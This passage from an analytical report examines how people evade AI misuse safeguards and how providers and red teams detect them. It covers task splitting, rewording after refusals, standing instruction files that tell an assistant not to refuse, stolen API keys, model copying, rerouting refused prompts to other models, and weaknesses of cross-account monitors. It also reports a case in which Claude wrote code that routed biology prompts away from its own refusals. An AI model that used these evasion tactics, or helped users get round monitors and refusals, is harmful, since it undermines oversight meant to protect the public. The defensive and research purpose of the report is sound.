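Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) reports that the company's public models now block most cyber work, which leaves a wide safety margin, and that it uses three access tiers to let professionals through. Anthropic tested this arrangement with five attempts at each of ten multistage attack exercises. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results for Claude Opus 5.5. Without verified access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. In the lowest tier, for defensive work, they stopped 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. In the second tier, for authorised attacks, they stopped none and the model completed 34.

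That is a 68% success rate, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the model's rate with no safeguards as 67.6%. The second tier still blocks some activities in real time, such as deploying ransomware, but the classifiers no longer hindered the work in these exercises. Preventing misuse then depends almost entirely on whether Anthropic admitted the right people, which the test doesn't measure.

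Gaining admission is harder than typing a false claim. To support their claim, GTG-1002's operators would have needed a firm with something like a recognised testing accreditation. A smaller firm can instead show Anthropic a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with qualifications in offensive security, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past year. A state could assemble all this through a front company or by recruiting someone inside a real firm, but it would have to plan well ahead and would leave names and documents for investigators.

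Vetting also burdens honest applicants. Anthropic aims to answer applications for defensive access within two days, but even that is slow for a company with an intruder in its network. The target for the second tier is two weeks, and high demand is currently making reviews longer. That tier is limited to 75 users per organisation and the top tier to 25. A security firm needs separate approval to use its access on behalf of clients, even if client work is its whole business. The second tier does not admit individuals, which excludes even skilled independent testers. Members must generally let Anthropic retain their data, and Anthropic warns them that they may still run into refusals and blocks on work their tier allows.

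OpenAI asks individuals for a government ID check and, since September 2026, a passkey stored on a physical device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the passkey protects an account after verification, when the account is much more valuable to a thief.

Smaller organisations can avoid the paperwork by going through a firm that has already done it. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) describes an OpenAI programme with 16 named partners, including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike. The partners use the models on their clients' systems, and the clients never get access to the models. No fixed set of safeguards applies to every job, so the limits on what a partner may test depend partly on what it and the client agree.

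Even a perfect identity check would not stop someone from lying about what he is allowed to attack. In-house teams applying for Anthropic's second tier must confirm that they have advance approval, but this is still only the applicant's word, though it now comes from a known organisation with something to lose. The published requirements do not call for Anthropic to contact the target's owner. A dishonest employee of an approved testing firm could use the model to attack a system that no client owns, and only monitoring might catch him. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for its current programme, says that such checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

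A signed, machine-readable statement from each target's owner would close much of this gap if a model's safeguards could check it before an attack began. This would work well for planned tests of a company's own systems but poorly for malware analysis, because the malware's owner would not sign such a statement.

The programmes also cover only computer security, and Anthropic's tiers do not change its safeguards in other fields, such as biology. The bulk-mail operator could not have used them to prove that 50 million people had joined Tubely, nor could an honest company use them to verify an old customer list. The model still has to judge such claims from the conversation.

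## Splitting a task and rewording its parts

Task splitting often requires no false claim, unlike a pretext, which depends on one that the model can reject. Someone who wants to steal passwords by email could ask for a login page, then for a script that emails everyone on a mailing list, then for a database that stores whatever people type into a form, all of which honest web developers routinely request.

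Improving a classifier that scores one request at a time can't fix this, because the thief and the developer may send identical text. The parts are harmful only in combination, and the thief can combine them on his own computer.

### How the work gets divided

Attackers in the logs that Talos collected spread risky work over several sessions and files, and built harmful components slowly. The most elaborate case is Hephaestus, a toolkit that can break into a network and set up lasting access unattended. Its operators ran campaigns for several months and compromised a series of victims, mostly in Southeast Asia. The toolkit has more than a dozen AI agents with narrow roles, such as scouting a target or handling cloud systems, and 15 numbered playbooks that each cover one stage. No agent's instructions contain the whole mission, so none receives a task that looks like a whole attack. The operators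 also seem to have preferred neutral verbs to openly aggressive ones.

Talos found little or no sign that a model objected, and plausibly credits the splitting. The lack of objections supports that explanation only where the agents ran on a model with safeguards, because uncensored models on an attacker's own machine have none to get past. Honest developers also give agents narrow roles, because a short, specific brief tends to produce better work, and hired testers use toolkits much like this one, so splitting isn't a sign of bad intent.

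Evidence of a user's intent can also emerge within a single conversation, but only after the model has helped. One man in the Talos logs, who understood little about programming, used a model to build a denial-of-service tool, which knocks websites offline by flooding them with traffic. He said he wanted to stress-test his home network's protection against such attacks. The model asked about the target, accepted his answers and wrote the tool. His real aim emerged when he asked for help with faults, because the machines connecting to his server were Android televisions, apparently nearly 2,000 of them. He insisted that they were his own virtual machines. The model eventually objected, but he already had the basic tool.

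He may not have planned this as evasion, but the order of his requests had the same effect as deliberate splitting, because the incriminating details came in the later ones. The late refusals still hindered him, since he couldn't repair the tool himself and had to argue with the model over every fault. A skilled programmer could have taken the first version and repaired it without the model.

### Neutral words for the same work

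After Claude objected to scoring radio staff on their politics, the coordinator in Bangui, whose case Anthropic tracks as GTG-04001, kept the scoring by relabelling it in neutral terms. The employees' jobs still depended partly on their politics.

A commercial operation that targeted voters in Malaysia did something similar, according to Anthropic. It used Claude to build a platform that ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X, and to draft dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude identified one dossier as material for political defamation and objected to language that openly evoked a psychological operation. After refusals, the operator negotiated more innocuous wording and kept building towards the same capability.

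People also rephrase refused requests for innocent reasons. Their first attempt may have been clumsy, or they may have dropped the part that led to the refusal. The deciding factor is whether the finished product would still serve the same purpose. A monitor with a record of the refusal can compare the two requests, but a classifier that scores only the new one can't. A refusal followed by a blander request for the same product is better evidence of misuse than either message alone.

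Some operators barely need to reword anything. One in Kenya asked Claude for political posts in batches of exactly 50 and used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands. He told the model to make the posts look like spontaneous public opinion, but a marketing agency might ask for that too. Anthropic found him after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeated violations on its own service.

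### Instructions that stay in force

Many coding assistants and agent platforms keep instruction files that the model reads in every session. An attacker can make his argument once in such a file and keep his later requests short and bland. The Russian-speaking fraudster who recorded that all his targets were "pre-approved" also used his assistant's memory to tell it not to refuse on ethical grounds or question his intentions. Talos considers this more durable than arguing over each prompt.

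The French-speaking credential thief had a file of 121 command patterns that his assistant could run without asking him. These approvals saved him time, but they only control when the assistant stops to check with its user, so they wouldn't have overcome a refusal.

Influence operations also use standing instructions. Anthropic describes one that it links to officials of the United Arab Emirates. In hundreds of sessions, the operation's "master doctrine file" gave Claude the same mission, to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally. A network aligned with an Iranian opposition group kept shared memory files that listed banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection, so its agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session.

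Splitting hides a project's purpose from the AI company, but an attacker who uses a doctrine file repeatedly sends the company a written statement of that purpose. The Emirati file also named the senior officials who were meant to receive the work. Anthropic says only that its own investigations found the operation, so it is unclear whether the file helped expose it. A monitor could find such a file if it reads everything the model reads, but not if it scores only the latest message. Having a file doesn't prove malicious intent, though. Talos found one that appeared to belong to an honest bug hunter, and it listed the systems he was and wasn't allowed to test and the reward for each class of flaw.

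### Adding up weak evidence

Each part of a split project may be slightly suspicious, and a monitor that sees several parts can combine them. Suppose (all the numbers here are invented) that one account in 10,000 belongs to someone building a forbidden tool. A monitor sees eight requests from one account, each three times as likely to come from such a person as from an honest user. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, each request triples the odds of misuse:

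(1 ÷ 9,999) × 3⁸ = 6,561 ÷ 9,999 ≈ 0.66

Odds of 0.66 to 1 are a probability of about 40%. After only one of these requests, the probability would have been 0.03%.

In a service with a million accounts, 100 would belong to attackers. If all 100 sent eight such requests, about 152 honest users would have sent a similar set by coincidence. Banning everyone who fits the pattern would therefore affect more honest users than attackers, but a human reviewer could read all of the roughly 252 accounts.

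If the attackers spread each project over four accounts that the provider can't link, with two parts in each, the odds of misuse for any one account rise only ninefold, to about 0.09%, assuming that attackers still hold one account in 10,000. The attackers send the same requests as before, but over 111,000 accounts now look as suspicious as theirs, which is too many for anyone to read.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the requests are independent within each group, so that sending one doesn't make an honest user, or an attacker, more likely to send the next. Real projects break this assumption, because an honest developer who asks for a login page will probably want a database too. Suppose the first request triples the odds of misuse, but each of the other seven, given what came before, raises them by only a fifth. Together, the eight requests multiply the odds by 3 × 1.2⁷, or about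 10.7, and the probability of misuse is 0.11% instead of 40%. A monitor that triples the odds at every request will therefore flag people who are doing ordinary work.

The assumption can also fail in the other direction. Eight requests may each look unremarkable but fit together in only one way, as the parts of a weapon might. Their separate scores then add up to almost nothing, although an expert who saw all eight would recognise the project. In both cases the monitor should estimate how likely an honest user would be to send the whole set, and how likely an attacker would be. This requires reading the requests together and working out what they are for.

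### Monitors that read several requests together

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether splitting a question helps an attacker in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They needed questions that guarded models refuse and weak models get wrong, because an attacker would have no reason to split any other kind. Of 4,800 candidates, they kept 50 on biology, along with some on cybersecurity. GPT-5 gave the right answer to about 1% of the biology questions when asked outright. When a weaker model split the questions, put the parts to GPT-5 and combined its answers, the rate was 45% to 51%, depending on how well the weaker model had learned to split them. The questions are multiple choice, so lucky guesses account for some of this. GPT-5 also answered only 48% of the parts, which suggests that this kind of attack leaves many refusals in the logs.

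The study scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard 3, a small classifier from Meta, scored 0.60 on single parts of split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of each attack raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

The researchers then tried to detect harmful users instead of harmful prompts. For each simulated user, the monitor kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests, and a model read them together. AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 when that model was a large one, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 when it was the small trained classifier. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the model's ability to work out how the parts relate, rather than from a longer list of scores.

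If the monitor reads only the most recent requests, a user can send enough harmless ones that it no longer reads the harmful ones. Keeping the most suspicious requests instead avoids this, but mixing in harmless requests still considerably increased false alarms for every classifier in the study. One likely reason is that a long history contains more requests that look suspicious by chance.

The 2025 study assumed that the provider could trace every request to one user. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, dropped that assumption. When an attacker split a hacking task within one conversation, an ordinary monitor that read the conversation caught essentially every attempt. When the attacker spread the parts over separate accounts, the monitor caught about 20%. So splitting alone is fairly weak against a monitor that reads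 the whole conversation, and much of the tactic's strength comes from preventing any single monitor from reading the parts together.

In response, they built a monitor that groups requests from all accounts that have similar content. When a group has gathered enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the worst of them together and decides whether to refuse the latest one. This second reading is rare, so about 99% of traffic has negligible extra delay. The team hid attacks in simulated traffic and compared the new monitor with one that read each conversation separately.

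| Honest conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Honest conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each conversation separately | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Each conversation separately | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The new monitor is a modest improvement. It flagged attacks up to 31% sooner, but an attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses just one harmful request, even if the attacker already has most of what he wanted. The researchers also found that the monitor's advantage narrows as honest traffic grows very large, and a real service probably has far more than 100 honest conversations for each harmful one.

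Grouping works because attackers repeat themselves. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes organised card fraud on an online platform in Southeast Asia, where attackers saved money by reusing the same emulators and scripts for different kinds of abuse. Signals that were weak individually accumulated around these shared tools. A man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news also repeated himself. His program always requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts, and Anthropic lists this format among the operation's indicators.

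In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove under stated assumptions that no monitor that sees only requests can keep both attacks and false blocks low when attackers can retry and nothing links their accounts. The paper's suggested remedies, such as stronger identity checks, leave users with somewhat less privacy or access.

### Flagging at the right moment

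A monitor can flag a harmful project too late to matter, as the denial-of-service case shows, or so early that it interrupts people who have done nothing wrong. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured this timing with about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents at work, covering split tasks and prompt injection. In each harmful transcript, they marked a window from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

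Each monitor was allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. A monitor that read the whole conversation so far flagged 96% of the split tasks, but at best 17% of its first flags fell inside the window. A design in which one model quotes the relevant passages and another judges the quotes had the best timing, with about 50% inside the window. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps.

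An early flag on a project that later turns harmful isn't obviously a mistake. The researchers inspected 21 early flags, and only one came in a conversation with no harmful content up to that point. Starting the window four messages earlier raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points. A provider that worries most about severe harm might welcome early flags if they lead to closer attention rather than a ban.

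In the same benchmark, a monitor given only the agent's current message still flagged 78% of the split tasks. The monitor was checking the agent's actions, and in these transcripts the agent eventually took the harmful step itself, such as sending stolen passwords to the attacker. Judging one message at a time therefore seems able to catch split tasks when the agent takes the harmful step, but an attacker who assembles the parts on his own computer never asks the agent to take it.

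Pramod and colleagues also made copies of the harmful conversations in which the agent refuses. Even when the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions flagged 28% to 48% of these copies with most of the models tested. The researchers count these flags as false alarms because no harm followed. That is reasonable if a flag interrupts the user, since the model has already declined. It makes less sense if the flag adds a note to the account's record, because an investigator might notice someone like the Malaysian operator through repeated refusals. A single model wrote the conversations, and AI raters marked where the harm in split tasks began, so the results are better evidence of how monitors differ than of how any of them would perform on real users.

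### What wider monitoring costs

A monitor that looks across requests has to store what people asked, and one that looks across accounts has to compare each person's requests with other people's. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". Almost all the people it watches are honest, and some of them ask about their health or their employer's secrets.

A provider can limit the intrusion by deleting logs quickly. But if it deletes everything after 30 days, as Anthropic generally does with prompts to its most capable models, it can't read the first parts of a campaign that runs for months, as the campaigns with Hephaestus did. It could instead keep a short summary of what each account seems to be working on. This stores less text, but the summary is a guess about a person's intentions, and a wrong guess may bias how the monitor interprets all of that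 person's later requests.

Monitoring also produces false alarms. At the 1.47% rate in the 2026 study, 14,700 of every million honest conversations would include at least one refusal. At the 10% rate that Pramod and colleagues allowed, the monitor would flag 100,000. As with other safeguards, many of these errors probably affect security staff, and a monitor with a memory may flag the same people repeatedly.

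### Testing with a stand-in project

A red team can imitate task splitting without building anything dangerous by using a stand-in, a harmless task that the safeguards are set to treat as forbidden. In the 2026 study, Brown and colleagues used exercises from public hacking benchmarks and had the monitor treat them as prohibited. They made clear that they weren't arguing for models to refuse such exercises in general. For the red-team test, they chose exercises that GPT-5.2 could solve and weaker models generally couldn't. This matters for measuring uplift, because an attacker gains nothing by splitting work that his own model can already do. In a separate test on hard exercises, a weaker model solved none on its own but 37% to 40% when it could pass parts to GPT-5.2.

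Six testers attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. They found that changes in vocabulary could scatter one project over several groups and delay its review. They also found that ambiguous requests stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to address both problems. To their surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because testers reused variants of the same attack under different IDs. The testers could see the monitor's scores and reset its memory, which real attackers can't do, so the results don't show how often real attacks would succeed.

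Counting answered parts is a poor way to score such a test, because a model may answer every part and still leave the tester with something that doesn't work. In the 2025 study, splitting lowered accuracy on questions the model was willing to answer directly. The team therefore needs to assemble the parts and test the result. It also needs to record when the first flag came. The invented example below uses a stand-in project with eight parts, and a flag alerts a reviewer.

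| Invented run | Parts answered | Assembled result | First flag | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | Works from part 6 | None | The safeguards missed the project |
| B | 8 | Works from part 6 | Part 7 | Too late to prevent the tool, though a ban could deny the attacker further help |
| C | 4 | Doesn't work | Part 4 | The safeguards stopped the project |
| D | 8 | Doesn't work | None | No detection, but no working tool either |

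A team that counted only answered parts would score A, B and D the same. If it counted only flags, B and C would look equally good.

Testers can also copy tactics from the published cases. To imitate the denial-of-service operator, a tester should keep asking for repairs after the tool works, because that was when the evidence appeared. To imitate the Malaysian operator, the tester should make the request blander after each refusal, and the team should check whether the product still does the same job. In some runs, the tester should state the purpose in a standing instruction file to find out whether the monitor reads it.

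The team also needs control runs in which someone asks for similar parts for an honest project. If the monitor flags those runs as often as it flags the stand-in, it is detecting people working on long projects, and its apparent success in run C is weak evidence that it can detect a split task.

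## Hidden identities, stolen access and switching models

To spread a project over accounts that a provider can't link, some attackers sign up under false identities, while others buy access from resellers or steal it. If one provider's safeguards still block part of the work, they can take that part to another model.

### What a ban costs the attacker

In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries the company doesn't serve. The company began investigating after a classifier blocked a grant application for experiments that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. The platform's operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform.

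Fast detection is worth much more when accounts are expensive, because the daily cost of being banned is roughly the price of a new account divided by the number of days it lasts. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an account costs an attacker $10 and lasts ten days. Bans then cost him $1 a day, and catching him twice as fast raises that to $2, which a criminal who earns thousands won't notice. If an identity check raises the price of an account to $500, the same improvement in detection raises his costs from $50 a day to $100.

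Attackers can get many accounts cheaply. Iranian propaganda officials got around Anthropic's block on their country with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which hide a user's location. An Iranian spyware developer used free accounts under 16 one-person organisations. OpenAI banned accounts it linked to a single Russian-language operator, who was developing malware and used proxies (relays that disguise where traffic comes from) and short-lived rented servers.

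Identity checks make evasion harder, but criminals have ways around them. A Russian-speaking group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020 sent people to fake verification pages that relayed a real check. Victims proved their identity to a genuine service, and the group captured the verified sessions. The group targeted other online services, not Anthropic, but any provider that relies on such checks has the same problem.

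A ban is also a greater loss when the account is hard to replace. A security firm that spent weeks gaining trusted access would lose far more than someone who opened a free account that morning.

### Stolen keys

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request so that the provider knows which customer to bill. Anyone who has the key can send requests as that customer. Companies accidentally leave keys in public code, mobile apps and websites, and thieves run scanners to find them.

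According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen API key or use it to run his own work at the owner's expense, and the provider will record that work as the owner's.

A French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, ran a campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. He built a scanner that found exposed keys and checked that they worked. His software then rotated among them, which mixed his requests with those of the keys' owners. He broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations he was tracking. He took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from one campaign-management platform. He also published a search service where visitors could look up people linked to the movement he opposed.

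A new account cost the attacker almost nothing. Banning the account behind a stolen key would also have punished the victim of the theft, and even cancelling the key can break the victim's software until they install a new key.

Several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to leak it, found AI keys while stealing other things from companies. Anthropic tracks these affiliates as GTG-50014. They moved their attack work onto the victims' keys and used one key for about three weeks. During that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and worked on a shop for stolen card details. The key's owner may not have been watching the bill, or the company's normal use may have been heavy enough to hide the attackers' use.

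Thieves can sell stolen keys to brokers, who supply resellers of discounted AI access. The resellers replace each key as it runs out. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. The software it had them install also stole their real Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. In a similar scheme, the malicious software stayed on the victim's computer and collected new logins whenever the old ones stopped working, so changing them doesn't help until someone removes the software.

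GTG-50020 targeted the AI companies' suppliers. The group had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial platforms, and had sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data. It then used prompt injection to extract the credentials held in an AI vendor's automated testing environment, including working keys from several AI providers. The group switched to those keys and continued attacking that vendor and others. In a follow-up campaign, it tried a similar method on about thirty AI companies in about four days.

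The group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model. According to Anthropic, all of them failed, and the stolen keys came from customers' systems, not its own. Anthropic doesn't say what stopped each attempt, so the case is weak evidence for any particular defence. But it does show that a provider's safeguards depend partly on how well outside firms protect their keys, especially firms that test models before release or face looser restrictions.

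### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation requires far more requests than most attacks because it trains a new model on the original model's answers. It's a standard method when the original model's owner agrees, but someone copying a model without permission has to make the requests look like they come from many ordinary customers.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported one such campaign against Gemini, in which more than 100,000 prompts seemed designed to reproduce the model's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems had recognised the campaign in real time. It attributed the copying attempts it saw to private companies and researchers around the world, and none to the state hacking groups it tracks.

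The campaigns Anthropic described in September were much larger. It attributed them to seven Chinese AI developers and counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July 2026 alone. For four of the developers, Anthropic gives enough detail to estimate the average number of exchanges per account. The averages below assume that the account and exchange counts cover the same period.

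| Developer named by Anthropic | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | Busiest day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

A limit on daily requests might have slowed Alibaba, but it would not have slowed Moonshot, whose average account was less active than those of many office workers. The averages may hide a few very busy accounts. Detecting the Moonshot campaign required evidence that its accounts were connected.

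These attributions are Anthropic's own, and Anthropic competes with all seven companies. They have some support from the US government. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese AI companies of systematic copying in the same week. The agencies' advisory is weaker corroboration if it used data from the same American companies.

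Having many accounts also lets an attacker experiment. One developer sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to make it reveal its full reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. An attacker with only one account would have risked losing it long before finishing the tests.

Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance-camera data about one man and asked whether his movements were abnormal. The customer thought he was using Moonshot's Kimi model, but his prohibited request reached Claude through an account registered to somebody else. An investigator who assumed that the account holder wrote the request would have been wrong about who wanted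 the surveillance and why.

Copying a model can enable misuse because the copy lacks the original's safeguards. In Anthropic's experiments, a copied model could gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the answers collected from the original contained little about either subject. Successful copying therefore gives attackers a better model to switch to.

### Moving to another model

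Using several models isn't necessarily a form of evasion. In October 2025, OpenAI described an influence operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other models. The operators may simply have chosen the model that suited each task.

Dividing work between providers can hide its purpose. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. A smaller model from another developer suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired, and a third model produced profile pictures. Anthropic received what looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange showed the deception or the charges to users. This has much the same effect as task splitting, except that the parts go to different companies, so no one company has logs of them all.

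Other actors switch models because one has refused a request. In October 2025 a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later he asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the operation had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. His other reports mentioned Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, running on the operators' own computers.

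The refusal doesn't seem to have prevented anything. The campaign did badly anyway, since the posts OpenAI found had hardly any readers, and the user said social media companies removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days. But when he returned to ChatGPT for editing, he gave OpenAI a detailed description of a programme with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

The actor in Talos's logs who took a refused job to an uncensored model did the same thing on a smaller scale. An uncensored model has been trained or altered so that it rarely refuses. Many are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them, so no company can review the requests or close the account.

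Switching can also be automatic. After the ban in May, the platform for life scientists sent more permissive models the biology prompts that Claude would refuse. Its developer wrote a test that failed if any of those prompts reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, because the developer had described the project as a way to fix excessive refusals. The scientists using the platform may never have known that their prompts were rerouted to avoid refusals.

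### What one provider's safeguards achieve

One possible objection to a provider's safeguards is that they only move attackers elsewhere. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reports that Cisco Talos found weak protection across models and platforms. Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*, like Campbell and colleagues, argues that safeguards slow defenders while attackers freely use models without them. In July 2026, for example, the AI platform Hugging Face was slowed in responding to a break-in because its main cloud model refused to analyse the forensic data.

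But the hackers in Talos's logs mostly used closed models, which run only on their developers' servers, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). They may have preferred closed models because the models were better, or they may have had no reason to switch, since the safeguards hardly hindered them. The logs can't show which explanation is right, because they mostly record what attackers do when safeguards are weak.

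In two of Anthropic's cases, safeguards on some models led people to use others. Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's cyber skills, but Fable's safeguards made the copying work badly. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they thought their safeguards were weaker. In the second case, a researcher in a country Anthropic doesn't serve spent weeks planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Classifiers blocked such work on the stronger models, so the researcher did all of it on two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mainly with data analysis and study design.

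Both actors found a substitute, so the sceptic is right that safeguards move people elsewhere. But the bird-flu researcher ended up with a much worse assistant. Zhipu may have lost less, because its substitutes included another company's best model.

A refusal denies an attacker at most the model's uplift, which is what it adds beyond the best alternative he can use. In an invented example, a guarded model would complete 60% of an attacker's tasks if it never refused, and the best uncensored model completes 50%. Perfect safeguards on the guarded model then lower his completion rate by 10 percentage points. If the uncensored model completes only 5%, they lower it by 55 points. The first case is probably closer to reality for propaganda posts, and the second may be closer for the hardest work in biology or computer security, at least until freely available models catch up.

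Attackers' behaviour suggests that the difference still matters to some of them. Talos was already reporting growing criminal use of uncensored and purpose-built models in 2025, according to Zawya's *Cisco Talos*. But Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal service whose sellers claimed it had its own independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial ones. The sellers apparently thought the guarded models were worth the trouble of jailbreaking. Key theft is weaker evidence of the same preference, because a stolen key also gives attackers free access.

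A provider that drives an attacker away can no longer see what he is doing. OpenAI learned about the campaign against Takaichi only because its author kept using ChatGPT for editing. A ban also has no effect on finished products. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with the engineering but left the system in place.

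On balance, one company's safeguards seem worth having for tasks that only a few models can do, provided the other companies with such models guard them about as well. The case for refusing is much weaker for tasks that any downloadable model can do. For those tasks, a provider may achieve more by watching for the few users whose work, taken together, is harmful.

### Linking accounts and noticing stolen keys

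Providers look for features that supposedly unrelated accounts share, such as network addresses, payment details, creation times and request formats. Anthropic found that one account working on smallpox-related viruses used the same proxies as a group of banned accounts. For copying campaigns, Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a set of accounts before acting, because banning accounts one at a time leaves the rest working. Even so, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000.

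Shared infrastructure can also mislead. Some of the accounts that served Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so what linked them was a proxy service with several customers. The account used to work on smallpox-related viruses belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. A monitor that adds up weak evidence by account would have combined all their requests and might have detected a project that no single person was working on. Honest people also share addresses, for instance in an office or on a commercial VPN, so a shared address is a better reason to investigate an account than to ban it.

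The best clue that a key has been stolen is a change in how it is used. If a company has used a key for a year to answer customers' questions, and the key is then used at night to analyse other firms' login systems, someone else is probably using it. The owner can often notice this sooner than the provider, because the owner knows what the software is supposed to do. A separate key for each product, with a spending limit on each, would make the change easier to see and limit the loss. Anthropic advises companies to protect AI keys as carefully as the credentials for their live systems.

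A provider that suspects resale or use from an unsupported country can ask the account holder for proof of identity. Anthropic does this and bans those who fail. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most honest users, but it works only if the provider first notices something odd. Customers are harder to monitor if the provider doesn't store their prompts. The platform for life scientists used an arrangement without prompt storage to hide its content, and its users continued to reach Claude through such an arrangement after the ban.

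Some defences don't depend on knowing who is asking. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training a copy of the model. Google says its defences can reduce the performance of a model trained on Gemini's answers.

Switching models is the hardest of these behaviours for one company to detect, because its logs don't show what the user does with another company's model. An investigator may later notice a user who returns with a finished version of something the model refused to make, as happened in the Takaichi case. Otherwise, companies have to share information. Anthropic gave details of the dating-app network to the developers of the other models involved, and to Apple and Google, whose app stores carried the apps.

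### Imitating these attackers with issued accounts

Red teams can't use stolen keys, even to test whether anyone would notice, and cheap access bought from a reseller may well rely on stolen keys. The provider can instead issue accounts and keys for the test and make them look unrelated by giving them different creation dates, payment records and network locations. The people running the test keep a list of these accounts and keys and withhold it from the staff and systems responsible for detection.

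To test whether bans work, a tester who loses one account continues the same stand-in project from a second. Suppose the provider takes four days to ban the first account. If it bans the second within hours, it has probably linked the two. If it takes another four days, it has probably detected the misuse from scratch, and an attacker who used 20 accounts in turn could work for 80 days. A team would miss this difference if it recorded only that both accounts were banned, and not how long each ban took.

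The team should also find out what led the detector to flag the second account. If one internal tool created all the accounts, they may share a trait that no real attacker's accounts would have. A detector that relied on that trait would look better in the test than it is.

A red team can imitate GTG-50014 by having one person use an issued key for ordinary work for a few weeks. A tester then uses the same key for a stand-in attack while the first person keeps working. The team records how long the provider takes to notice and whether it warns the supposed owner. The team also needs a control run in which the key passes to a colleague with a new but honest project. If the provider reacts just as strongly to the colleague, it is detecting any change in use, and a growing company would constantly trigger false alarms.

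To imitate an attacker who switches models, the tester keeps an uncensored model on an isolated computer and gives it every part of the stand-in project that the guarded model refuses. The team then has the uncensored model do the whole project alone and compares the two results. If they are equally good, the guarded model added nothing to what the attacker could already do. If only the combined version works, the parts that the guarded model completed gave the attacker real help, even though it refused everything that looked dangerous.

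## Fooling AI systems that screen content

An attacker who has used a model to write malware or propaganda still has to deliver it to victims, and an AI filter may block it. Companies use these filters to sort email, detect malware, moderate posts and adverts, and check identity documents. The attacker often needs only one item to get through, and can often see whether it did.

### Feedback and repeated tries

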